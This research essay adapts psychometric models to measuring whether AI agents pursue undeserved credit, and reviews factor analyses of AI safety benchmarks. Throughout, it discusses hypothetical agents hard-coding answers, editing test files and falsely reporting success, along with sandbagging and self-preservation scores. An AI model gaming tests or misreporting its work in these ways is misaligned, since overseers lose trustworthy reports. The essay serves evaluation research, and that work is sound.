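In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that the standard models of psychological measurement make sense only if the hidden variable exists independently of the test. Suppose John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test. Psychologists accept that this ranking may be wrong and calculate the probability of such an error. But the ranking can be wrong only if John and Jane have true levels of intelligence that are distinct from their scores.

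They add that if a variable is only a score, each set of questions defines a different variable. Two laboratories using different sets of questions then couldn't disagree about the same goal.

Evaluators of AI systems worry that a behavioral score can misrepresent a system's goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behavior becomes a weaker signal of alignment as systems become more capable, because a system with misaligned objectives may behave well when that is useful to it. This worry makes sense only if the goal is something more than the score.

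According to Borsboom and colleagues, realism about a hidden variable implies a reflective model, since the variable comes first and causes the scores. They consider formative models more compatible with treating the variable as a construction or a summary. Their argument gives good support to the view that goals cause behaviors, but it doesn't show that behaviors become unrelated once the goal is fixed. A real goal can cause behaviors that compete with each other, and some models allow for this competition while still treating the goal as the cause.

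Realism about the goal also doesn't determine how an individual system behaves. In the 120-system example, an agent with the goal has a 1/3 chance of hard-coding. This could mean every agent with the goal picks a route at random on each task, or that a third of them always hard-code and the others never do. Borsboom and colleagues make the same distinction for people. If John has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, either John is unpredictable or 70% of people at his level always get it right.

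Some researchers argue that the usual data can't establish whether a model of differences between people also describes each person. To find out, psychologists would have to ask one person the same question many times and erase the person's memory after each answer. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2017) responds to Weinberger's claim that a hidden variable can be a cause only if it acts within individuals. He credits Weinberger with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind these models are.

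Evaluators of AI systems are in a better position because they can run the same system hundreds of times from the same starting point, with no memory of earlier runs, and see whether it varies its route.

### The interpretationist view

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a quite different view, that having a goal is partly a matter of behaving in a certain pattern. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) calls this view interpretationism. Roughly, a system has certain beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if we can explain its behavior well by assuming that it has them and acts rationally.

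Dennett imagines a Martian who predicts people's movements by tracking every particle. An Earthling overhears a phone call and predicts that a man will soon come home with his boss and a bottle of wine, without needing to know which streets they will take. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett's description of patterns of belief, desire and intention as persisting despite physical variations that "might as well be considered random". Substitutable routes to a goal are a good example of such variation. It may be hard to predict whether an agent will hard-code answers or alter the tests, but easy to predict that it will get the credit somehow.

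*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the idea to an AI agent whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent had many conversations during the day that little would unify without that goal, so interpretationists can reasonably attribute the goal to it. The case doesn't favor them over realists, though, because the goal was also stored as text that the agent used for planning.

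If a goal consists in a pattern of behavior, an index of that pattern is a sensible measure of the goal. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* makes a similar claim about personality, that being hot-tempered is nothing more than having dispositions such as responding angrily to minor provocations and being slow to cool off. These dispositions constitute the hot temper rather than cause it. This view supports a composite but not a causal-indicator model, which requires the behaviors and the goal to be separate.

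The index would also need to cover more than the rates of the three behaviors. Suppose two agents each hard-code in 60 of 100 runs. When an evaluator makes hard-coding useless, one agent starts altering the test file, while the other keeps writing special cases that no longer pass. Both agents had an original sum of 60, but the goal of getting credit explains only the behavior of the agent that switched. An interpretationist should therefore also measure how agents respond when a behavior stops working.

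Even then, behavior may fit several interpretations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the attribution of goals to language models as very underdetermined, because researchers are often unsure about a model's beliefs as well as its goals. An agent that falsely reports success may want credit and know that its code fails, or it may want to be accurate and mistakenly believe that the code works.

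The crucial question in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to best explain them. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, adding one sentence about following the specification stopped all the cheating. A strong, stable goal of getting credit explains that result poorly, although a weaker goal that clear instructions can override might still explain it.

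Realists and interpretationists could agree about most experiments. If two systems have the same scores until a route closes and then behave differently, both can conclude that the systems have different goals. They would still disagree about systems that behave identically in every possible situation but for different internal reasons. Evaluators may never face that case, but realists have an additional reason to look inside a system, because a goal might be detectable there before it affects behavior.

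### When acting strengthens the goal

Behavior can cause a goal if training rewards the behavior. Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to do what earned a reward. An agent that hard-codes answers during training and receives full marks might acquire a stronger habit of hard-coding or a stronger goal of getting credit by any route.

Each model in *Countdown-Code* ended up cheating in only one way. This fits either explanation, because a model with a general goal might also keep using one method as long as it worked.

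van der Maas and colleagues describe a similar kind of feedback in human intelligence, where better performance can increase motivation and motivation can improve performance. In their model, each ability grows partly by itself and partly because other abilities grow. The limits on the different abilities are uncorrelated, so the model has no single source of individual differences. All the abilities nevertheless end up positively correlated. If every ability influences every other equally, the covariances are exactly those of a one-factor model with equal loadings.

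Something similar could happen in training. If success at hard-coding made an agent more willing to alter tests, and success at altering tests made it more willing to hard-code, the two behaviors might come to correlate positively because they had strengthened each other, even if the agent had no common goal behind them at the start.

Acts that earned rewards during training may have helped to form an agent's goal, but its acts in a later test battery are effects of that goal. Edwards and Bagozzi discuss a similar case, in which people form an attitude only when a researcher asks about it in a survey. The question comes before the attitude, but the attitude still comes before the recorded answer. Altering a test file could likewise be a cause of the goal during training and an effect of it during the battery. If nobody updates the system during the battery and it has no memory between runs,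 what it does in one run can't strengthen its goal in the next.

A developer with detailed training records could therefore build a defensible MIMIC model. Its causal indicators would be counts of how often training rewarded each kind of cheating, and its effect indicators would be behaviors in the later battery. The model would then have the correct causal direction on both sides of the goal, but the behaviors on the effect side could still substitute for one another.

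## Models in which one goal drives competing behaviors

If a goal causes several competing behaviors, the measurement model has to keep that causal direction and still allow negative correlations between the behaviors. It can do so by dropping either local independence or rising response curves, since Holland and Rosenbaum's theorem rules out negative correlations only when both assumptions hold.

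### Negative residual correlations

The smallest change is to keep the one-factor model but let its ε terms covary. The covariance between two behaviors is then

Cov(y_i, y_j) = λ_i λ_j Var(η) + Cov(ε_i, ε_j)

The last term, the residual covariance, measures how the two behaviors vary together among systems with the same goal. It is negative if the routes compete. In the example with 120 systems, the goal adds 0.2 to each correlation and competition subtracts 0.4, which leaves −0.2.

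The evaluator sees only the −0.2. Three behaviors supply six numbers: three variances and three covariances. With Var(η) set to 1, the ordinary one-factor model already has six unknowns, and freeing the residual covariances adds three more. Even if the evaluator assumes that the three loadings are equal, any loading from 0 to about 0.45 fits the example perfectly. The true loading is 0.45, but a loading of 0, which would mean that no goal lies behind the behaviors, fits equally well.

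Adding more routes to the goal doesn't make the model testable if all the residual variances and covariances are free. For k behaviors, there are k(k + 1)/2 observed variances and covariances, and the same number of residual ones. The residuals can therefore reproduce any observed variances and covariances before the evaluator estimates any loadings.

One remedy is to assume that every pair of routes competes equally. With four routes, this leaves nine unknowns to estimate from ten observed variances and covariances. But if the loadings are about equal, every covariance is the same sum of a squared loading and a residual covariance, and the two parts can't be estimated separately. Epskamp, Rhemtulla and Borsboom (2016), in *Generalized Network Psychometrics*, instead treat the residuals as a network of direct links between indicators. They show that such models can be identified even though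 local independence fails, and their algorithms for finding the links performed adequately in simulations. This approach should work best when few pairs are linked, but all the routes to one goal may compete with one another.

A better remedy is to add the two measures of the goal suggested earlier for a MIMIC model (how much less work an agent does when credit is guaranteed, and its choice of tasks with lax grading). The model then has five indicators, with 15 variances and covariances from which to estimate 13 parameters. This leaves two restrictions, which together make up the proportionality constraint that a MIMIC model of the same five variables also imposes.

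The goal is the cause of the routes in the factor model and their effect in the MIMIC model. Both models allow any covariances among the routes, so they fit equally well whatever the data are.

Negative residual correlations can also arise without competition. Habing and Roussos (2003), in *On the Need for Negative Local Item Dependence*, argue that people often overlook negative dependence because they are unclear about which trait they are holding fixed. They proved that it must occur when an analyst uses a single score, such as the number of right answers, to summarize data that come from several traits. As an extreme case, suppose four unrelated behaviors are each present in half of all systems. Among systems that show exactly two of the four, any pair of behaviors correlates at −1/3, because a system that shows one behavior can show only one of the other three. So an evaluator who compares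 systems with equal totals will find negative correlations whether or not the behaviors compete.

Straat, van der Ark and Sijtsma (2016), in *Using Conditional Association to Identify Locally Independent Item Sets*, avoid this by leaving the pair out of the total. In their calculations for a five-item test, pairs with negative local dependence had a negative covariance about 50% of the time without adjustment, and 77% of the time among people with the same score on the other items. In the 120-system example, hard-coding correlates at −0.25 with altering the test file among the 100 agents that don't report falsely.

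The procedure then deletes items until no suspicious pairs remain. On simulated data from 1,000 people, it removed at least one item from at least 90% of the negatively dependent pairs. Deleting items is a mistake when behaviors are substitutable, because each deleted item is a way of pursuing the goal that the evaluator no longer measures.

Test batteries for AI systems rarely cover 1,000 systems, so chance is a bigger problem. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) studied grading criteria for AI outputs with only 48 outputs per prompt. To account for chance, the researchers simulated data that satisfied local independence exactly, ran them through the same analysis, and set a threshold that 5% of pairs would cross by chance. They counted pairs with excess negative and excess positive dependence separately.

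A negative residual that passes such a check still has no unique explanation. *On the Modeling of Local Dependence* (Noventa, Spoto and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that models with several hidden variables are empirically indistinguishable from models with one hidden variable and dependent items. An evaluator could therefore describe the same data as one goal with competing routes, or as a goal plus separate preferences for particular routes. These descriptions may well be compatible, since one reason routes compete across systems is that different systems favor different routes. But an evaluator who adds hidden variables typically has to know in advance which items belong together, as the survey *Item Response Theory* (2021) points out.

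### Latent classes

The hidden variable doesn't have to be a quantity. In a latent-class model, each system belongs to one of several unobserved groups, and

P(y₁, y₂, y₃) = Σ_c π_c × P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c) × P(y₃ | c)

Here π_c is the share of systems in class c. Multiplying the three probabilities assumes local independence, meaning that the behaviors are unrelated within a class. But the classes have no order, so no response curve has to rise.

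For the three routes, one class lacks the goal and each of the other three prefers a different route. The model fits the 120 agents exactly if half of them are in the first class and a sixth are in each of the others. Hard-coding and altering the test file compete among agents with the goal, but not within a class, because agents in the same class prefer the same route.

Three yes-or-no behaviors have eight possible patterns, which give seven independent proportions. A model with four classes has 15 unknowns (three class shares and 12 probabilities), so the evaluator has to simplify it, for example by using one high rate for every favorite route and one low rate for everything else. Even the simplified model can't be fully estimated from one run per agent. Suppose half of the agents have the goal and always act on it, or three quarters have it and act on it two thirds of the time. In both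 cases half of the agents cheat, and the tables are identical. Repeated runs would quickly distinguish the two cases, because an agent that cheats in two thirds of its runs has only a 1 in 59,000 chance of behaving well in ten runs in a row.

Agents don't always fit neatly into the classes. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, for example, Qwen3.7-Plus cheated one way more often but also used the other. An agent that picked a route at random on every run would need a class of its own. An agent that used only an unmeasured route would end up in the class without the goal.

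Behaviors can also remain related among agents in the same class, for instance if agents that alter the tests then write misleading reports to hide it. *Markov Network for Modeling Local Item Dependence in Cognitively Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) warns that such dependence can distort estimates in a related family of models, and uses a network to represent the dependence.

A more basic weakness is that nothing in the equation links the three classes that cheat. An evaluator may call them three ways of pursuing one goal, but the model would fit just as well if they were three unrelated habits. The model also doesn't predict what a system will do when its preferred way of cheating is unavailable.

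### A two-stage choice model

Competition can be built into the model as a penalty for doing two things at once. Noventa and colleagues review an approach by Hoskens and De Boeck that gives each combination of two yes-or-no behaviors a weight. Written for a goal of strength G, the weight is

exp[x₁(aG − b₁) + x₂(aG − b₂) − x₁x₂b₁₂]

where x is 1 if the behavior occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing a combination's weight by the sum of all four gives its probability. A positive b₁₂ makes it less likely that both behaviors occur. Take a system for which aG equals both b₁ and b₂. Across its runs, the two behaviors correlate at 0 if b₁₂ is 0, and at −0.38 if b₁₂ is 2. As the penalty grows without limit, the correlation approaches −0.5 and the system never does both. It then simply chooses one behavior, the other, or neither.

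A two-stage model separates the decision to act from the choice of route:

P(route j) = q(G) × exp(u_j) / Σ_k exp(u_k)

The first factor, q(G), is the chance that a system seeks undeserved credit at all, and it rises with the strength of the goal. The second is a multinomial choice rule, where u_j is how attractive route j is to the system. That attractiveness may reflect effort, the chance of success or habit. The sum covers only the available routes.

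Suh and Bolt developed models with a similar structure for multiple-choice tests. In these models, a test taker tries to solve the problem before considering the answer options. An analyst can merge all the wrong answers without changing the form of the curve for the right one. Merging the routes here likewise leaves q(G) unchanged. This supports counting the runs in which a system used any route, at least if the routes' attractiveness gives no information about G.

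Within a single run, a system that takes one route to the goal does not take the others, so the behaviors correlate negatively. Across systems, the sign of the correlation depends on whether the systems differ more in the strength of the goal or in the routes they prefer, as in the earlier model with shares of effort.

Suppose an agent seeks undeserved credit in 60% of its runs, and the three routes have u values of 1.10 for hard-coding, 0.69 for altering the test file and 0 for false reports. The exponentials of these values give weights of about 3, 2 and 1, so in 100 runs we expect 30 uses of hard-coding, 20 altered test files and 10 false reports. If the evaluator then locks the test file, the remaining weights are 3 and 1, and we expect the 60 runs to divide into 45 with hard-coding and 15 with false reports.

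| Situation | Hard-codes | Alters tests | Reports falsely | Does none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All routes open | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| File locked, two-stage model | 45 | 0 | 15 | 40 |
| File locked, doing nothing is one of the options | 37.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 50 |
| File locked, agent switches only to hard-coding | 50 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

Hard-coding is three times as common as false reporting both before and after the change. The rule guarantees this, because the ratio of exp(u₁) to exp(u₃) doesn't depend on which other routes exist. Economists call this property "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

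It is doubtful for these routes, because hard-coding is a much closer substitute for altering the test file than a false report is. An agent that wants the tests to pass might therefore switch entirely to hard-coding, as in the last row. The rule's predictions also depend on how the evaluator lists the routes. If the evaluator split altering the test file into changing expected values and deleting checks, and gave each the old weight of 2, the predicted share of cheating that involves the test file would rise from a third to a half. Applying the rule first to groups of close substitutes, then within each group, avoids both problems but requires estimating more quantities.

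The model also assumes that closing a route leaves the total at 60 runs. The third row of the table shows a version without this assumption, in which the choice has a single stage and doing none of the three behaviors is a fourth option with a weight of 4. Both versions give the same rates before the file is locked. After it is locked, the single-stage version predicts that half of the runs that would have involved tampering will involve none of the three behaviors.

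With every route open, the observed rates can't contradict the model, because each agent has three rates and the model has three unknowns: q(G) and two differences in attractiveness. Locking the file supplies two new rates without adding an unknown, so the evaluator can check both the total and the ratio. These checks require a record of each run, and each run must involve at most one route. If cheating and misleading reports occur in the same run, the evaluator has to treat each combination of routes as a separate option, which makes seven options for three routes.

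### Ideal-point models

Some behaviors are most common at a middle level of a trait. *Two types of single-peaked data* gives the example of attitudes to abortion, which run from strongly against to strongly in favor. People agree most with the statements closest to their own position, so a moderate statement gets less support from people at either extreme. Models that assume this pattern are called ideal-point or unfolding models. According to *Why Factor-Analysis Often Is the Incorrect Model for Analyzing Bipolar Concepts* (Vanschuur and Kiers, 1994), factor analysis of such data often produces an artificial extra factor.

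Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, apply the idea to AI systems. They argue that more of a capability never hurts, but that a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. Their equation for the chance of success on a task is

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The system's propensity is θ, and b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of the band that suits the task. The first curve penalizes too little of the propensity and the second penalizes too much. The researchers choose A and adjust the slope a so that success is certain in the middle of the band and has a probability of about 0.5 at its edges.

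For example, a system that prefers red has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, a wider band of preferences allows the correct choice, including quite strong preferences for red.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four propensities: preference for red or blue, risk aversion, extraversion or introversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the tendency to answer beyond what one knows. They wrote 1,412 multiple-choice questions with AI help, had GPT-4.1 set the band for each question, and instructed 12 models to adopt each propensity at seven levels. The instructed and estimated levels correlated at 0.9 or more for most combinations of model and propensity. The exceptions included a Nemotron model whose instructed and estimated levels of introversion correlated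 at only 0.12.

They then trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer each of 360 other questions correctly, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Classifiers that used only the capabilities each question demands averaged about 0.68. Adding the band for ultracrepidarianism raised the average to about 0.69. On six existing benchmarks, adding propensities improved predictions by 0.019 when the classifier had not seen the benchmark, with gains for 10 of 12 models. On benchmarks it had seen, the gain of 0.0015 was indistinguishable from zero.

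The improvements are small, though the one on new benchmarks is unlikely to be due to chance. Replacing each band with its midpoint generally made predictions worse, so the width of the band matters. However, none of these comparisons tests the two-sided curve against a rising one, and the predicted outcome is task success rather than how often a system misbehaves.

An ideal-point model can also produce negative correlations between behaviors that aren't substitutes. Suppose agents differ in how much they trust a test that contradicts the instructions. Those with little trust correct the test file, those with a lot of trust write code to fit the test, and those in between leave the conflict unresolved and wrongly report that everything works. None of them is seeking undeserved credit. Suppose also that there are 20 agents at each of three levels of trust (1, 2 and 3), and that the equation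 above gives the chance of each behavior, with a band one unit wide around each level and a basic slope of 1. An agent then always shows the behavior that matches its level and shows a neighboring one about 2.5% of the time.

The three correlations are then −0.45, −0.45 and −0.52, close to the −0.5 among the 60 goal-holders in the earlier example. But local independence holds, and no behavior replaces another. For example, if the evaluator locks the test file, the agents that distrust the test have no reason to write code that fits it.

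An upper limit makes little sense for the goal of getting credit, because wanting credit more shouldn't make a system seek it less. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prove that their equation becomes an ordinary rising curve when the upper limit goes to infinity. Use of a particular route to credit could still peak at a middle strength of the goal. For example, agents with a moderate goal might rely on false reports, while those with a stronger goal switch to hard-coding because it works more often. That would be substitution, so a peak doesn't rule out substitution either.

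### Choosing among the models

The models differ most in what could prove them wrong.

| Model | What causes what | What would count against it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model with negative residuals | The goal causes the behaviors | Nothing if all residuals are free; with two extra measures, a failed proportionality constraint | Rates for many systems and two separate measures of the goal |
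| Latent classes | Class membership causes the behaviors | Behaviors that remain related within a class | Repeated runs of many systems |
| Two-stage choice | The goal causes action, and attractiveness decides the route | A wrong total or wrong shares after a route closes | A record of each run, with routes open and closed |
| Ideal points | A trait causes each behavior near a certain level | Blocking one behavior increases another | Many systems, and behaviors or tasks placed along the trait |
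| Composite | The behaviors make up the score | Nothing, unless it has to predict an outcome | Rates and chosen weights |

For the three routes, the two-stage choice model is the best starting point, though its rule about relative shares is probably too simple. It needs only one system, which an evaluator can run hundreds of times, whereas the factor and latent-class models need many systems. It also predicts, before anyone locks the test file, how often the agent will use each remaining route afterward. If the total amount of cheating matches the prediction but the shares don't, the evaluator can group the close substitutes and keep the rest of the model. If the agent stops cheating altogether, that is much stronger evidence against the idea that it would use any available route to get credit.

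## What factor analyses of AI test batteries have found

Researchers have mostly analyzed AI safety tests with factor models and related methods, and they disagree about how many hidden variables are needed to explain the scores. In one battery from 2026, almost all the scores correlated positively with one another, a pattern called a positive manifold. Other studies from the same year found that one factor was not enough and that some safety scores fall as others rise. These tests rarely gave a model several routes to one goal on the same occasion, so the first result is only weak evidence against substitution, and the others are only weak evidence for it.

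### A nearly complete positive manifold

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models from nine developers in 904 scenarios that put them under pressure. The scenarios covered 37 behaviors, including sycophancy, power-seeking and privacy protection. In one, a user whose subscription business loses $90 on every customer asks for help polishing the financial projections. If the model objects, the user cites past success at raising money. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5, with higher scores for better behavior.

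Of the 666 correlations between pairs of behaviors, 95.3% were positive, and the average was 0.54. The first principal component captured 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%. A comparison with random data of the same size supported keeping just the first component. On that component, 36 of the 37 behaviors had positive loadings, from 0.23 for not sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) to 0.96 for avoiding strategic deception. Cronbach's alpha was 0.978, partly because the battery is long. With 37 behaviors, alpha would reach 0.90 even if the average correlation were 0.2.

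The exception was self-preservation, with a loading of −0.113. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that models with better general scores are less inclined to preserve themselves. Their scoring rules imply the opposite. A model gets a 5 for supporting a kill switch and a 1 for arguing against it, so a negative loading means models that behaved better elsewhere supported the switch slightly less. Neither reading has much support, because the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.21 with 24 models, and the most negative correlation between self-preservation and any other behavior was −0.26.

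The small sample also makes the positive results less precise than they look. If the 24 models were independent, a correlation of 0.54 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.77, but several come from the same developer. The battery includes more behaviors than there are models in the sample, and Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the factor structure may not be stable.

Capability may explain part of the pattern. Among the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many capability tests, the general alignment score correlated with capability at 0.72, so capability accounts for about 52% of the general score's variance. If capability is related to each behavior only through the general score, removing its influence would lower the average correlation between behaviors from 0.54 to roughly 0.36. Something else would have to explain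 the rest. Petrova and Burden suggest that developers may apply similar training to all of these behaviors, which could make the scores rise together even if no single property of the models caused this.

### Batteries that need more than one factor

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) got a different result when they analyzed eight widely used safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark using item response theory, which predicts whether a model passes an item from the model's ability and the item's difficulty. They then ran a factor analysis on these estimates for the 134 models with complete scores.

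One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Three factors passed one common test of fit but failed another, and some criteria favored two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore regard only the need for at least two as a robust conclusion. They interpret the three factors as follows:

- Refusal strictness covers three tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB) and one of whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful (OR-Bench-Hard).
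- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, and Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests.
- Contextual harm covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65.

The same grouping could come from how the benchmarks score responses. All four in the first group use a language model as the judge. The two in the second use a classifier and a text-similarity model, and the two in the third search the response for particular strings. Differences in scoring might explain why Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench aren't grouped with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, even though they too test refusal of harmful requests.

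Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found such an effect in a larger collection. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that ranked the models reliably. For the benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they tested whether two benchmarks rank models more similarly when they share a concept or a scoring format. The use of a language-model judge strongly predicted similarity, with a coefficient of 0.53, while a shared concept had a coefficient of −0.06. When they also separated multiple-choice questions from exact matching of free answers, both format and concept predicted similarity, but format was still the stronger predictor.

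Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks for the same concept, such as refusal or bias, often ranked models quite differently. Because a safety concept may have several parts, they don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made. They cite Bollen and Lennox and give the example of the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that need not correlate.

Even a single benchmark may need more than one dimension. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the HarmBench responses of 81 AI models on HELM Safety, a public Stanford leaderboard. The researchers fitted statistical models to 80% of the responses and used them to predict the rest. The best one-dimensional model gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of about 72%. This rose to 77% in a model with separate dimensions for direct harmful requests, harmful requests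 within a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

The copyright items most clearly reflect a different influence, because whether a model can reproduce a text depends mostly on whether it memorized that text in training. When Stewart and colleagues removed those items, two dimensions still predicted better than one, but only by about one percentage point on the same measure.

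A single dimension did not fit the data here, although the three factors all correlated positively, at 0.45 to 0.79. The reason is that the benchmark's items depend on partly different properties of a model, so the poor fit isn't evidence of substitution. Reproducing a protected text in response to one prompt does not reduce a model's reason to help with a cyberattack in response to another.

A multilingual study supports a single factor. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations and collected ten responses to each. The first factor's eigenvalue, a measure of how much variance it captures, was 7.37 times the second's. Models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others. On a second dataset the ratio was 3.31, just above the paper's threshold of 3.

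The weaker result may come from noise, since the second dataset had only one response per prompt. Zhang and colleagues simulated data with one true factor and found that the first component captured 24% of the variance with one response per prompt and 73% with ten. An analyst with only one response per prompt could therefore miss a real factor.

The studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because their batteries test different behaviors. Zhang and colleagues tested only harmful requests. Petrova and Burden covered far more behaviors, 37 in all, but did not include excessive refusal, although their judge was supposed to reward helpfulness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included a test that cautious models tend to fail, and that test had the strongest negative correlations in their data.

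### Refusal and over-refusal

In that data, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other and at −0.67 to −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. Desai and colleagues also found a strong inverse relationship between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks. This is probably because HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward a model for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards it for answering harmless ones. A very cautious model refuses both kinds of request, so it does well on the first two benchmarks and badly on the third.

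The sign rule supports this reading, since it allows one positive and two negative correlations. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score makes all three correlations positive and raises the alpha they imply from −0.87 to 0.91. In the example with 120 systems, alpha was −1, but all three correlations were negative, so no reversal could have made them all positive.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models' ranks on a refusal composite were harder to estimate when the composite ignored the direction of scoring. Their raw composite was the plain average of the three benchmarks, whose correlations with one another averaged −0.18. When they estimated each model's rank on it from 25 well-chosen test items, the estimated and actual ranks correlated at 0.79. After they reversed the scores on OR-Bench-Hard, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.78, and the estimated and actual ranks correlated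 at 0.96. In the raw composite, a stricter model gained points on two benchmarks and lost them on the third, so much of the information about strictness canceled out.

The reversal is justified here because both kinds of test count refusals. A negative correlation alone would not justify it. In the earlier example with two routes, reversing one produced a score unrelated to the goal. The corrected refusal composite also measures strictness rather than safety, since a model that refused every request would get the top score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

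None of this is evidence of substitution, because refusing a request for malware does not reduce a model's need to answer a harmless question about computer security.

### Noise, ceilings and related models

Many weak correlations have duller explanations. If the errors in two scores are unrelated, the expected correlation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the scores' reliabilities, meaning the share of each score's variance that comes from real differences between models. Reliabilities lie between 0 and 1, so independent errors pull a correlation toward zero but don't reverse its sign, except by chance in a small sample.

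Ceiling effects lower reliability because models that all score near the maximum hardly differ. In Petrova and Burden's battery, six behaviors had positive loadings below 0.5. Four of them, including sandbagging and awareness of being evaluated, averaged 4.58 or more out of 5. Their loadings may be low more because the tests were easy than because the behaviors are weakly related. Stewart and colleagues had to set aside three of the four HELM Safety datasets on harmful requests because models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average.

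Rare behaviors cause a similar problem. Suppose two kinds of misconduct each occur in 2% of runs on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between models, and the true rates correlate at 0.8. The observed rates would correlate at only about 0.29 with 50 runs per model, and at about 0.74 with 1,000.

Judges add their own errors. Petrova and Burden found that their AI judge's scores correlated well with human ratings, at 0.84, but the judge and the humans rarely agreed on which faults a response contained. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues retested models, the typical model's result changed on 25% of TruthfulQA items, compared with 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items. The difference may come from both the models' answers and the scoring.

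Coarse scoring also discards information. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) report in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on rates of binary outcomes such as pass or fail. An evaluator who has only a pass rate can't tell which of several routes a model used when it failed.

Errors that two scores share raise the correlation between them, while independent errors lower it. For example, if one judge scores a model generously on everything because of its writing style, all the correlations rise. Petrova and Burden checked for a related bias by comparing three judges from different companies, and found almost no favoritism by the Claude judge toward Claude models. That check can't rule out a preference that all three judges share.

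Testing many configurations doesn't help much if they are nearly the same model. Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations came from 16 base models at up to four randomness settings, and the settings made very little difference to the estimated abilities. The standard error of a correlation near zero would be about 0.13 for 61 independent models and about 0.26 for 16, and the larger figure is probably closer to the real uncertainty.

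Models from one developer can also share strengths and weaknesses. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal, 13 HarmBench items still showed clear differences between the two companies' models. Only one item did when they matched the models separately on each of the three item types. So differences in what developers prioritize could produce negative correlations, even if no model ever replaces one behavior with another.

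AHB and TruthfulQA, for example, correlated at −0.56 across the 134 models. A negative correlation that strong in a sample that large needs an explanation other than noise. The two tests may reward different things, or cautious models may give evasive answers that the TruthfulQA scorer marks as untruthful. An ideal-point model could also produce a negative correlation. Substitution is a poor explanation, because refusing a harmful request and answering a factual question truthfully are not two ways to get the same thing.

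### How a shared cause can hide substitution

The opposite mistake is to treat a positive manifold as evidence that behaviors don't compete. Let A be anything that moves all the behaviors in the same direction, such as capability or common safety training. Let c_i be its effect on behavior i, and suppose it is unrelated to the goal η and to the residuals. Adding it to the factor model gives

Cov(y_i, y_j) = λ_i λ_j Var(η) + c_i c_j Var(A) + Cov(ε_i, ε_j)

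The effects c_i all have the same sign, so the middle term is positive for every pair. Competition between routes makes the last term negative, but the analyst sees only the total.

Suppose three behaviors each have a variance of 1 before a shared cause is added, and competition gives every pair a covariance of −0.4. A shared cause that adds v to each variance also adds v to every covariance. The correlation between any two behaviors is then (v − 0.4)/(1 + v), compared with v/(1 + v) without competition.

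| Variance added by the shared cause | Correlation without competition | Correlation with competition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The last correlation is close to the average of 0.54 in Petrova and Burden's battery. A correlation of 0.54 could mean that a shared cause accounts for 54% of the variance in each behavior and the behaviors don't compete, or that the shared cause accounts for 67% and they compete strongly. We can't tell which is true from the correlations alone.

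In a long battery, even a weak shared cause can hide competition. The average correlation among 37 behaviors can't be lower than −1/36, or about −0.03, because a lower average would make the variance of their total negative. If all 37 competed as strongly as possible, a shared cause that accounted for less than 3% of each behavior's variance could bring the average back to zero. More realistically, competition would affect a few small groups of behaviors and barely change the average over all 666 pairs.

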